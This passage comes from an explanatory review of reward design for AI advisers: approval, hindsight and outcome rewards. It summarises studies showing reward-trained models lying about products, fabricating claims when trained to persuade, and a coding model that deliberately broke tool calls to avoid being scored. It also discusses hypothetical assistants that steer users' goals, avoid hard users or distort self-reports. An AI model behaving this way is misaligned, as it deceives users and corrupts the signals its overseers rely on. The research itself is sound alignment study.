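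Suppose there is a 20% chance that B really has 8K resolution (an invented figure). Buying B then has an expected utility of −0.6. Buying C has an expected utility of 0.94, slightly less than 1 because B might have been a cheaper suitable choice. But a customer who believes the false claim about B expects a utility of 1. The lie therefore scores 0.06 higher than honest advice in foresight and 1.54 lower in hindsight. By the tilting formula from the first section, with β at 0.1, training on even the 0.06 advantage multiplies the odds of the lie relative to the honest reply by 1.8.

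Liang and colleagues used training ratings from Llama-3.1-70B rather than from humans. The model played a customer who talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy from each, and said which service was more satisfactory. For immediate approval, it compared the services using only the conversations. For *partial hindsight*, it was first told whether the items it had bought met the requirement. For *oracle hindsight*, it was given all the outcome information. The researchers then trained two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 such comparisons per task.

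To check the simulated customer, the researchers gave ten of the scenarios to people, with 30 participants for each. In all ten, most participants preferred the same shop as the simulated customer, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out that it agrees with the majority about shops only 75% of the time.

The table shows how Llama-2-7B did after training with a reward model. The satisfaction ratings come from the simulated customer, on a scale from −1 to 1.

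| Training signal | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes from the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes from the chatbot's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement. On average, customers would have been better off buying nothing, yet their satisfaction was almost perfect. A method that trained directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, did less damage, with a utility of −0.51. In the last row, the small world model predicted outcomes less accurately, but training with it still brought utility above zero, which supports the claim that the world model need not be very good.

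The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B as an adviser on restaurants and online courses. Customers needed a particular feature, such as a gluten-free menu or a course certificate. Approval training again raised immediate satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight training raised utility. These tasks have the same form as the shopping task, with three options and a hidden table of features, so the results don't show that the method works for other kinds of advice.

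Training on shopping alone also had modest effects on general tests. On a set of tests for made-up information, where higher scores are better, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44, the approval-trained version 0.43 and the hindsight-trained version 0.50. In a test of sycophancy, changing the user's stated preference changed the original model's answers 68.5% of the time, the approval-trained version's 70.0% and the hindsight-trained version's 66.7%.

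### How approval training changed the chatbot's claims

The same group examined the approval-trained models more closely in a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech made without regard to whether it is true. The group varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest item and recorded how often it claimed that the item had the feature the customer wanted.

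| What the chatbot knew about the feature | Claimed it was present, before training | After approval training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also tested whether the model had become confused, by giving it multiple-choice questions and using the probabilities of its answers to measure its beliefs. Its beliefs had changed less than its claims. An index of indifference to truth, equal to 1 minus the size of the correlation between beliefs and claims, rose by 0.285 after approval training. The theory predicts this pattern, because a customer who can't check a claim gives it the same rating whether it is true or false.

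Approval training also made half-truths more harmful. A half-truth might praise a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks. Before training, half-truths were associated with a 0.49 drop in the customer's utility, after accounting for three other kinds of misleading language. After training, the drop was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for claims made without evidence. These estimates depend on another language model's labels, which usually matched the majority view of human judges, but the judges often disagreed about which replies were misleading.

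The four kinds of misleading language rose by 27% to 58% in the shop, but only by about 4% to 10% on two other sets of prompts, which covered many kinds of assistant and political questions. The main experiments in the follow-up did not include a hindsight-trained model, so they don't show whether hindsight makes half-truths less common.

### Two hundred real buyers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to test two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate approval and the other on partial hindsight. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used each version. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature or the price. They then decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether the item met the requirement. All participants rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether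 to keep or return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret.

| | Approval-trained | Hindsight-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The approval-trained chatbot's rating fell by more than a point once people knew what they had bought, while the hindsight-trained chatbot's barely changed. People who used the hindsight-trained chatbot were also much better off on the utility measure. This is direct evidence from people that a rating given after the outcome can distinguish between two assistants that look equally good beforehand.

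The human ratings are weaker evidence that people *reward* misleading replies. The approval-trained chatbot's advantage in the immediate rating was only 0.05 points, well within chance for groups of this size. People didn't penalise the misleading version, but they didn't clearly prefer it either. The simulated customer's rating of the approval-trained Llama-2 model was much higher, equivalent to about 4.9 out of 5. The chatbot that people rated had a different base model, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the human ratings suggest that real approval might have pushed the chatbot less strongly towards lying than the simulated ratings did.

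Immediate ratings were also more informative when the chatbot was honest. Higher immediate ratings went with higher utility among people who used the hindsight-trained version, but the two were not significantly related among those who used the approval-trained version. This fits Goodhart's law, since immediate ratings tracked utility only for the chatbot that was not trained to maximize them.

The study made hindsight unusually easy. The requirement was fixed and was either met or not, and participants learned which within minutes. They chose from a few set questions and received replies that the researchers had generated in advance. Ten people in each group judged the same script, so the 200 participants provide evidence about only ten scenarios. The researchers also assigned the requirement, and nothing in the conversation could change what participants wanted.

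### What the buyer never finds out

Liang and colleagues also published a case where hindsight training failed. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but could not see the prices. Both options had adjustable racks, but option A cost $950 and option B cost $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot told the customer that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought it.

The customer's utility was 0.81, because a suitable dishwasher was available for $180 less. But with partial hindsight, the customer learned only that A did have adjustable racks, and so had no reason to lower the rating. The researchers describe the chatbot's answer as withholding information, though its claim that only A qualified was also false. They acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices or deceive customers about them, because customers learn nothing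 about the items they didn't buy.

Full information about every option would expose the lie, and the theory assumes something close to this, since $U$ includes the loss from missing the cheaper dishwasher. Outside a simulation, people rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information, so they would not have found out if a chatbot had wrongly put them off a good purchase. The same was true of the simulated travellers whom a chatbot talked out of booking in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

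With many products, even using the item doesn't clearly show the buyer whether the advice was good. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book by searching or by talking to an AI, and some conditions included commercial persuasion. People in every group were highly confident that their book was a good fit, with no significant differences between groups. They made that judgement immediately, and some may have been disappointed later. But a reader who quite enjoys a promoted book won't know that another one would have suited her better.

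### From product tables to open-ended advice

Simulating the consequences of advice avoids the wait for real results and the harm that bad advice could do to real people. But much of the advice people want from an assistant concerns decisions with no known correct answer. In these cases, the simulator has to predict the consequences instead of checking a product's features.

In the television example, if the world model put the chance that B had 8K resolution above 87%, it would score buying B higher than buying C, even if the true chance was 20%. The chatbot would then get a higher reward for leading customers to B, whether it lied about the resolution or just recommended B warmly. Similarly, if a simulator overestimated how well cafés do, training would reward an assistant for encouraging people to open them. Keeping the world model independent of the conversation stops a reply from inflating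 the forecast, but doesn't correct a forecast that was already wrong.

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to studying open-ended advice. Its system asks a language model what events might follow if people acted on a draft reply. It then identifies groups who would be affected, predicts their concerns and rewrites the reply accordingly. The researchers also trained a model on the rewritten replies. They tested the system without this training on prompts from three safety datasets, using GPT-4o to compare the rewritten replies with those from three other methods. The rewritten replies won between 50% and 99% of the comparisons, depending on the dataset, the model and the rival method.

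This shows that thinking through consequences can change a reply in ways that another model judges to be better. It doesn't show that the advice would turn out better, because GPT-4o judged only the text of the replies and nobody acted on them. Sun and colleagues also found errors in the projected events. Failures of cause and effect made up 72% of these errors, and the researchers acknowledge that the system doesn't model how uncertain each chain of events is. In one success they present, based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the system predicted investigations and public anger. They removed the names and dates, but a model trained on accounts of the scandal could still have recognised it.

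*Augur* (2026) tested more directly whether a simulated aftermath improves a model's judgement. Four models judged 50 decisions, once from the title alone and once with a simulation of how people would react over time. The simulation raised accuracy by an average of 5.5 percentage points, just short of the 6-point threshold for success that the researchers had set in advance. GPT-5.2 improved from 46% to 66%, while a Claude Opus model, which already scored 84% from the title, fell by 4 points. A simulation may therefore help a weak judge more than a strong one.

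Other methods look ahead, but not as far as the actual consequences. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates the rest of a conversation and rewards replies that lead to a better one, but it doesn't simulate what happens after the conversation ends. Kumar and colleagues asked raters to imagine someone following the advice for several months, but the raters were still predicting the results, and a misleading reply can make their predictions too favorable.

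People can also rate open-ended help after they have had time to use it. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), participants set goals with a chatbot or a questionnaire, or were in a control group. Straight afterwards, people were more willing to recommend the chatbot than the control activity, by 0.86 standard deviations. Two weeks later, the difference was 0.32. The immediate ratings exaggerated the chatbot's lasting appeal but were right to favour it, since the study found that it helped people make progress. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that people had learned more about the chatbot's value, because enthusiasm often fades anyway.

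A single real outcome also depends partly on luck. If sound advice has a 10% chance of failing, about one user in ten will see it fail and may rate it lower. A real user experiences only one outcome, but a simulator can average over many possible outcomes for the same person, as the formula for hindsight value does.

### Still the user's judgement

Hindsight ratings depend on results, but they differ from a pure outcome reward. Liang and colleagues asked the simulated customer which service was more satisfactory, given both the conversation and the outcome, instead of training the chatbot directly on their utility formula, which sets in advance how much a missing feature or an extra $200 counts. A real customer could forgive a small overpayment or mark down a rude chatbot that found the right television. The rating can therefore reflect things the formula leaves out, but a chatbot can still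 raise its score by being charming.

The method therefore falls between rewarding outcomes and rewarding endorsement. The user gives her own verdict with some of the relevant facts, but she may not know what the alternatives were or have thought about whether this was the kind of help she wanted. An assistant can still gain by steering her towards choices that tend to get good ratings, because her state of mind determines what she does.

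The customer's preferences may also change, although the theory behind hindsight ratings assumes they stay fixed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that if they do change, her rating depends on when she gives it. If a chatbot persuades her that she never needed 8K resolution, she may rate a cheaper TV highly in hindsight, much as Alice in the first section approved of her bad diet. The rating would not show whether the advice was sensible or had talked her out of something she had good reason to want.

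## How can a reward for outcomes teach an assistant to steer its user?

A developer could base the reward on the result of the advice, such as money saved or symptoms relieved, instead of on the user's verdict. Charming the user would then raise the reward only if it changed the result. But almost every result of advice depends on what the user does afterwards, so an assistant can raise its reward by changing what the user wants, attempts or reports, as well as by giving better help.

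Experiments that rewarded models for sales, votes or changing people's minds mostly made them less truthful, and a coding model trained on its users' responses learned to avoid tasks it was likely to fail. No published study appears to have trained an advice model on what later happened in real users' lives. The case that such a model would steer people rests on theory, these related experiments and how people behave when they are judged on their results.

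### From a reply to a measured result

Everitt and colleagues study incentives by drawing *causal influence diagrams*. Squares stand for a system's decisions, circles for other things that can vary and diamonds for the reward. An arrow means that one thing can affect another. For an assistant rewarded for its users' savings, the main line of the diagram would be:

reply → user's state of mind → what the user does → savings after a year → reward

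A user's state of mind includes their beliefs, goals and mood. A reply can also influence the reward in other ways. If users report their own savings, their state of mind also directly affects the figure they report. If the reward is an average over users, a reply can affect it by changing who stays long enough to be counted.

An assistant can have an incentive to influence its user's goals only if its reply can affect those goals and the goals can in turn affect the reward. Even then, the incentive may be absent, because the influence might be too weak or might not raise the score.

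When an assistant gives advice, the honest line also passes through the user's state of mind, because the assistant can't help people save without affecting what they believe or decide. The diagram uses the same arrow for explaining compound interest to someone and for frightening them out of a holiday, so it shows where steering could happen but not whether a given influence is steering or help.

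### Help that the measure leaves out

Suppose an AI debt adviser is rewarded according to how much its users have repaid after six months. One user needs a repayment plan, but she also needs to work out how to tell her husband and why she keeps borrowing. When the assistant uses a turn to discuss her marriage, it isn't working on the repayments that determine its reward.

Economists have analysed the same problem in employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the main version of the model, a worker divides attention among several tasks and minds only how much attention they take in total, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. An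 employer should therefore reward a task less strongly when the tasks competing with it are hard to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even when one task can be measured well and workers respond strongly to pay.

An invented example shows how a score can rise while the benefit to the user falls. Suppose the debt adviser has ten turns and spends $a$ of them on repayments and $b$ on everything else. The benefit to the user is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so each further turn on a subject helps less than the one before, but the score measures only the part from repayments. An even split gives a total benefit of 4.5. Spending all ten turns on repayments raises the measured part by 41%, from 2.2 to 3.2, but lowers the total benefit by 29%.

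The comparison with employees is imperfect. A teacher on a fixed wage may still care about the students. For a model, the closest equivalent is leaving the measure out of the reward, and the model then keeps whatever habits its earlier training gave it. The argument also depends on the tasks competing for attention. If paying off the debt makes it easier for the user to talk to her husband, rewarding repayment also helps with that conversation.

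### Easier goals and easier users

A developer might try to respect each user's own aims by rewarding the assistant whenever the user meets a goal she has set. For example, an AI fitness coach might get a reward of 1 if the user meets her goal within a year and 0 if she doesn't. She wants to run a marathon, and with good coaching she has a 30% chance. If the coach talks her into aiming for a daily walk instead, the chance is 90%. With β at 0.1, the tilting formula from the first section multiplies by about 400 the odds that the coach talks her into the walk rather than coaching her for the marathon.

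Sometimes the walk is the better goal, and a good human coach would suggest it. But the assistant gets the same reward whether the marathon was unrealistic or just hard.

The user's goal is part of the reward function here, so changing the goal changes how the coach is scored from then on. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this kind of tampering with a small grid world in which an agent should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone. One tile controls whether a diamond counts as +1 or −1, another does the same for rocks, and the agent can flip either setting by standing on its tile. The agent scores highest by making both count as +1 and then collecting everything. Persuading a user to be content with whatever she was going to achieve anyway would raise the coach's score in much the same way.

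An assistant can also raise its average outcome without changing people's goals, by avoiding the people least likely to reach them. The scolding budgeting assistant in the first section did this by driving off users who were losing money. A politer assistant could give people with complicated finances short, discouraging answers, or refer them to a professional whether or not they could afford one.

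Good evidence shows that people respond to scores in this way. New York and Pennsylvania published "report cards" on the results of heart bypass surgery. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied the effects in *Is More Information Better?*, using national data on patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. Hospitals gave fewer bypass operations to severely ill patients and instead used less effective treatments that the cards didn't cover. They gave healthier patients more bypass surgery in place of other heart treatments.

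The cards also improved the match between patients and hospitals, one of the benefits their supporters had hoped for. On balance, though, the health system used more resources, and patients, particularly sicker ones, had worse results. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the cards reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

A hospital could improve its figures this way while reporting every operation accurately. Adjusting the scores for how ill patients were would help only as far as the records included what the surgeon could see. The same difficulty would arise with an assistant, which may notice signs of a hard case during a long conversation that an intake form would miss. An assistant usually can't refuse a user outright as a surgeon can, but it can make the user less inclined to come back.

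### Changing the report or overriding the choice

Many of the most important outcomes, such as pain, mood and loneliness, are subjective, so measuring them depends on what the person reports. Suppose an assistant for people with low mood is rewarded based on their answers to a symptom questionnaire after eight weeks. It could increase its reward by helping them sleep and see friends, but also by persuading them that constant tiredness is normal and not worth mentioning, or by reminding them of every small success just before the questionnaire arrives.

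Everitt and colleagues would class this as corrupting the information that reaches the reward function. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Corrupted information is harder to distinguish from real improvement with symptoms than with a car's position, because good therapy also changes how people interpret what they feel. Someone who no longer treats a racing heart as a sign of disaster has improved, and her questionnaire answers should reflect that.

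They also note that this incentive is weaker when a system relies on the same observations as its reward function, because corrupting them makes its own job harder. An assistant needs to know how a user is really feeling to choose useful advice. But a questionnaire at the end of the programme is a separate source, so the assistant loses nothing if the user describes her symptoms accurately in conversation and then plays them down on the form.

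A bank balance is harder to distort, but a reward based on one can still teach an assistant to work against the user. Suppose a careers assistant is rewarded according to the user's income two years later. A user wants to take a lower-paid job near her sick father. The assistant explains what the move would do to her pension, mentions her prospects of promotion, and says little about her father. She stays where she is and earns more. Everything the assistant said was true and her income was measured accurately, but the assistant steered her away from the job she wanted and towards the option that earned it a higher reward. Reply C in the café example did the same when it talked the user out of the plan.

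Resisting what a user wants at the moment isn't always wrong. A person trying to stop gambling may want an assistant that argues with him on a bad evening. His case can't be distinguished by income and savings from that of the woman with the sick father, because the difference is in what each of them would later endorse.

### Why a longer horizon adds an incentive

If a developer's score for a reply also covers the following month, the assistant can gain reward by making the user more dependent, more cautious or easier to satisfy during that month. These changes bring no extra reward when the developer scores the reply on the spot, because the score then depends only on the impression the reply makes at that moment.

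The effect is easiest to see in a test that Krueger and colleagues built from the prisoner's dilemma, a game about cooperation and betrayal. In their version, a learner plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating costs it 0.5 in the current round and adds 1 in the next. If the learner multiplies next-round rewards by a weight $\gamma$, cooperating is worthwhile when

$$-0.5 + \gamma \times 1 > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } \gamma > 0.5$$

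A learner that considers only the present round has $\gamma = 0$ and should never cooperate. Cooperating here means giving up some reward now to make later rewards easier to get. For example, the fitness coach might give up half a point of progress this week to lower the user's ambitions, then gain a whole point next week because the new goal is so easy.

An outer training loop like the one in the first section can defeat the obvious precaution of training only on immediate rewards. Even with the discount factor $\gamma$ set to 0, the learner still invested in the future when an outer loop maximized its total reward over several rounds. The learner did not do so when the outer loop maximized reward over only one round.

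Q-learning, a different method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating in three of five runs with no outer loop. The learner usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly experienced cooperation just after an earlier act of cooperation had raised the reward, and it therefore overestimated the value of cooperating.

A company can create an outer loop in product development without recognizing it as one. If it trains its assistant on single replies but releases whichever version has the best three-month figures, it is selecting for effects over three months. This selection is much weaker than training because the company compares only a handful of versions. Nobody has measured how much steering it produces.

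The problem may also grow as systems become more capable. In the simulated news recommender described in the first section, the outer loop caused larger changes in users only among systems that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy. But Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that showing people an article on a topic always raised their interest in it. The simulation therefore shows how a training method can make an incentive affect a system's behavior, but it doesn't show how easily real people change.

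Experiments with chat models have so far provided little evidence on whether a longer horizon makes steering worse, because the longer runs by Williams and colleagues were too unstable. A longer horizon also has a clear benefit, because it gives the results of bad advice, such as the praise for the café, time to appear.

### When the operator chooses the outcome

The debt adviser, the coach and the careers assistant all pursue something the user also wants, at least up to a point. The company that operates an assistant may prefer other results, such as a sale or another half-hour of use. A customer who asks whether to buy a new phone wants a good decision, which may be to keep the old one, but an assistant trained on sales gets no reward for that advice.

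Sales and votes also differ from savings because they happen before the person finds out whether the message was true. So as measures of truthfulness, they are closer to immediate approval than to a result in the user's life.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what such rewards teach. They had two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. In each task, 20 simulated people with different biographies, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read two messages and chose one. The researchers then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. The table shows the results of a second version of the training, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

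| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the number of deaths in a bombing from 78 to 80. But the increase was small for the two sales models, at about one extra misleading pitch in every 300, and in the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became more accurate while still winning more readers.

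The abstract makes the effects seem stronger than the table does. It reports relative increases, which look large when the starting rate is low, and for elections it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and education instead of biographies, misleading sales claims still rose by 18% on average and populist rhetoric by 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

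The gain in sales appeal carried over to people. In 56.2% of 925 comparisons, participants said the trained Llama model's description would make them more likely to buy, almost exactly the rate in simulation. But they never received a product, so they couldn't discover that the case wasn't silicone. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might reduce the harm.

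Directly rewarding a model for changing a listener's mind has produced a much larger effect in simulation. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by another language model. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

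A model with 4 billion parameters raised a sceptical juror's probability, which started at 10%, by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. The number of claims it invented rose from about one per trial to more than six. After training, it made false claims in 73% of trials with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials with a sceptical one. A single language model played the juror and counted the false claims, so the exact figures depend on its judgement.

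The models also invented more in conversations about nutrition, which they had not been trained on. In these conversations, a simulated nutritionist persuades a patient to improve their energy levels, an aim the patient presumably shares. The test covered only 28 cases.

Wei and colleagues also looked at which tactics went with larger changes in the juror's belief. Misrepresenting evidence and pressing the juror to update went with some of the largest changes, but so did ordinary logical arguments. Training rewarded whatever moved the juror, true or false, and the models learned that making things up worked. Not all of their false claims were deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising them as false, even when the researchers asked about them outside the trial.

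These skills can also work on listeners the model wasn't trained to persuade. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that small models trained to persuade one simulated listener also became more persuasive to two other models.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 British adults in total, on models that tried to change people's political opinions. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far each reply would shift the person's view. In some conditions, the assistant drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

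In two open Llama models, choosing replies this way moved opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. The researchers checked more than 466,000 factual claims, using language models and professional fact-checkers. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate.

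The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the open models, choosing replies by their predicted effect added about one factual claim per conversation. Across styles of argument, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added only about 0.4 points. An assistant can therefore steer people without finding their individual weaknesses. However, these results concern political opinions and may not apply well to conversations about debt or illness, where people disclose more and have more to lose.

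A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original change in their opinions. Influence that lasts this long could still affect a user's decisions when a delayed reward arrives.

### A coding model trained on live users

The closest thing to outcome training in a working product is how the code-editor company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 Cursor post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company gives users the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. The cycle takes about five hours.

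In a comparison with live users, the updated model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. An edit that stays is an early result in the user's work, and both the user and the company want it. The post gives no margins of error for these figures.

Training also taught Composer two ways to avoid being scored. The model uses tools to read files and run commands, and at first the company discarded every example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail a task, so the failure didn't count against it. Like the hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania, it improved its record by keeping hard cases out. The company fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

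The other problem was that Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This was harder to recognise as a problem, since a question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. Meta's training on hearts had made its chatbot ask too few questions, but Composer's reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking. Composer's rate of editing fell sharply until the company noticed and changed the reward.

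Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulated test, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to finish their work, so they complain about each trick, and their complaints serve as bug reports. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

The argument is convincing for a coding assistant that stops writing code, but less so for one that changes what users attempt. Suppose Composer had learned to talk people out of ambitious rewrites and into small repairs. More of its edits would survive, fewer people would complain, and the rate of editing might not fall. There is no evidence that Composer did this, but the signals Cursor describes would probably have rewarded it.

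### Checks, delay and noise

Like hindsight ratings, outcome rewards discourage many of the lies that rewards for approval encourage, since a user told about a savings account that doesn't exist will earn no interest from it. The persuasion experiments based their rewards on what an audience believed or chose, and nothing that happened later could lower the score, so they don't contradict this. Even a reward for sales minus refunds would penalise the false silicone claim, if buyers noticed and took the trouble to return the case.

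But checking results does little against steering that relies on true statements. The careers assistant told no lies, and a more accurate record of the user's income would only confirm its success.

Real outcomes are also slow and noisy, which might keep a model from learning to steer at all. Suppose that a better style of advice raises people's savings by $100 a year, and that savings have a standard deviation of $5,000 across people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, a company would need to follow about 39,000 people with each style for a year. Cursor could release about 1,750 versions of Composer in that time. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's autocomplete model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company can see which suggestions users accept. Even with so much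 data, Jackson and colleagues describe the live signal for Composer as noisy and say that progress takes large batches.

A year's savings can't be traced to particular replies, so an excellent suggestion may get no more credit than the small talk around it.

However, these obstacles also slow the learning of good advice, and they affect some strategies more than others. The number of people needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. If discouraging every risky plan raised average savings by $1,000, about 390 people with each style would be enough to detect it. A general habit of discouragement would also appear in most of a user's conversations, so the reward could reinforce it without identifying which conversation affected the outcome. Training on slow, noisy outcomes might therefore teach an assistant blunt steering well before it taught careful help.

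## What counts as reflective endorsement, and what would rewarding it teach?

The careers assistant in the previous section earned its reward by keeping a woman in a well-paid job, far from her sick father. A reward based on her endorsement could take her father into account, because she could say two years later whether this was the help she had wanted. It could also correct the hasty approval of reply A in the café example, since the user would know about the weak figures by the time they judged the reply. Developers would not have to decide in advance how much a pension is worth compared with time with a parent.

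The idea draws on the common experience that better information improves what we want. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) gives the example of a thirsty person who stops wanting the liquid in a glass after learning that it is poison.

"Endorsement" can mean approval the user gives beforehand, a judgment the user makes afterwards, or the answer an ideally informed version of the user would give. These can disagree, and rewarding each would teach an assistant something different.

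| Version | What the user is judging | How a model could raise its score without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Consent in advance | Whether they want this help, given the facts | Framing the choice to get a yes, or serving present wants at the expense of later ones |
| Judgement in hindsight | Whether, having seen the result, they wanted this help | Making people content with whatever happened |
| Idealised judge | What they would want for themselves if they knew everything relevant | Convincing whoever predicts the ideal self's answer |

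### Consent in advance

Advance consent works well for people who already know what they want. In *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2017) defends a test that he and the economist Richard Thaler proposed for nudges, which influence a choice but leave people free to choose differently. A nudge passes if it makes people better off by their own judgement. In one of Sunstein's examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text reminders. An assistant rewarded for help that Luke had agreed to beforehand would have good reason to send the same reminders.

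People can also consent to help against temptation. The gambler in the previous section could agree in advance to let an assistant argue with him when he is tempted to gamble.

It is unclear how many people want such help. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had a self-control problem, and 70% said they did. The economist Sugden (2017), replying to Sunstein in a paper with the same title, *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, objects that the question began by telling people that many others believe they have such a problem, which is itself a nudge. He prefers to look at how many people use tools that restrict them. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a button to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly 0.1% of users. That is a weekly figure from one firm, but it suggests that far fewer people consent to a particular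 restraint than admit to a weakness.

Consent also depends on how someone explains the choice. Sunstein describes Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. He agrees if his doctor emphasises what he could lose by refusing, and declines if the doctor emphasises what he could lose by going ahead. Both explanations can be true. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 1 when a patient consents to a treatment plan, and that a balanced explanation gets consent from 60% of patients and a one-sided one from 85%. With β at 0.1, the tilting formula from the first section multiplies the odds of the assistant choosing the one-sided explanation over the balanced one by about 12.

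A developer could reduce this incentive by giving patients a fixed sheet of facts that the assistant can't edit, but the assistant could still influence patients through the conversation before they see the sheet.

Even a well-informed endorsement reflects what the person wants at the time. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. If the reward stays fixed to his initial views, it favors encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he knows it may not make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. An assistant rewarded according to his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though, as a poet, he rates each further period at −10.

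### Judgement in hindsight

Asking for the verdict afterwards gives the unhappy poet a say and lets people take account of facts that nobody had at the start. But people often come to like what they were given.

Sunstein imagines a woman, Mary, who prefers whichever health plan she is automatically enrolled in, whether it is a cheap one with limited cover or an expensive one with broad cover. Her approval is sincere in either case. If an assistant gets the same score for both plans, Mary's endorsements would never correct a starting model that happened to favour the expensive plan, even if the cheap one suited her better.

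Sunstein accepts that Mary's own judgement can't settle which plan to give her. He thinks the choice requires inquiring directly into her welfare, or evidence about what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. But he argues that checking whether people later approve rules out some options. If an employer makes salads the most visible food in a cafeteria and a customer ends up with lunches she dislikes, the nudge fails his test. A hindsight reward would likewise penalise a lot of bad advice, because people often regret following it.

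Sugden argues that the later judgement can change too. Just before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that emphasises the opposite risks and wish he had declined. His verdict depends on how he is looking at the choice when someone asks, so a doctor can't use it to decide how to present the choice. An assistant still talking to Thomas when the survey arrives could also influence his verdict.

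A hindsight reward therefore reinforces making people content with what happened, whether through good advice or by lowering their expectations. People can also be content while mistaken, like the Claude users who kept false beliefs and still rated their conversations well.

### Luck in the verdict

People also judge decisions by how they turned out, even when the result was luck. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this *outcome bias* in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). Students read about medical decisions and gambles that other people had made under uncertainty. They knew everything relevant that the decision-makers had known, yet rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good. Those asked whether results should affect such ratings said they should not.

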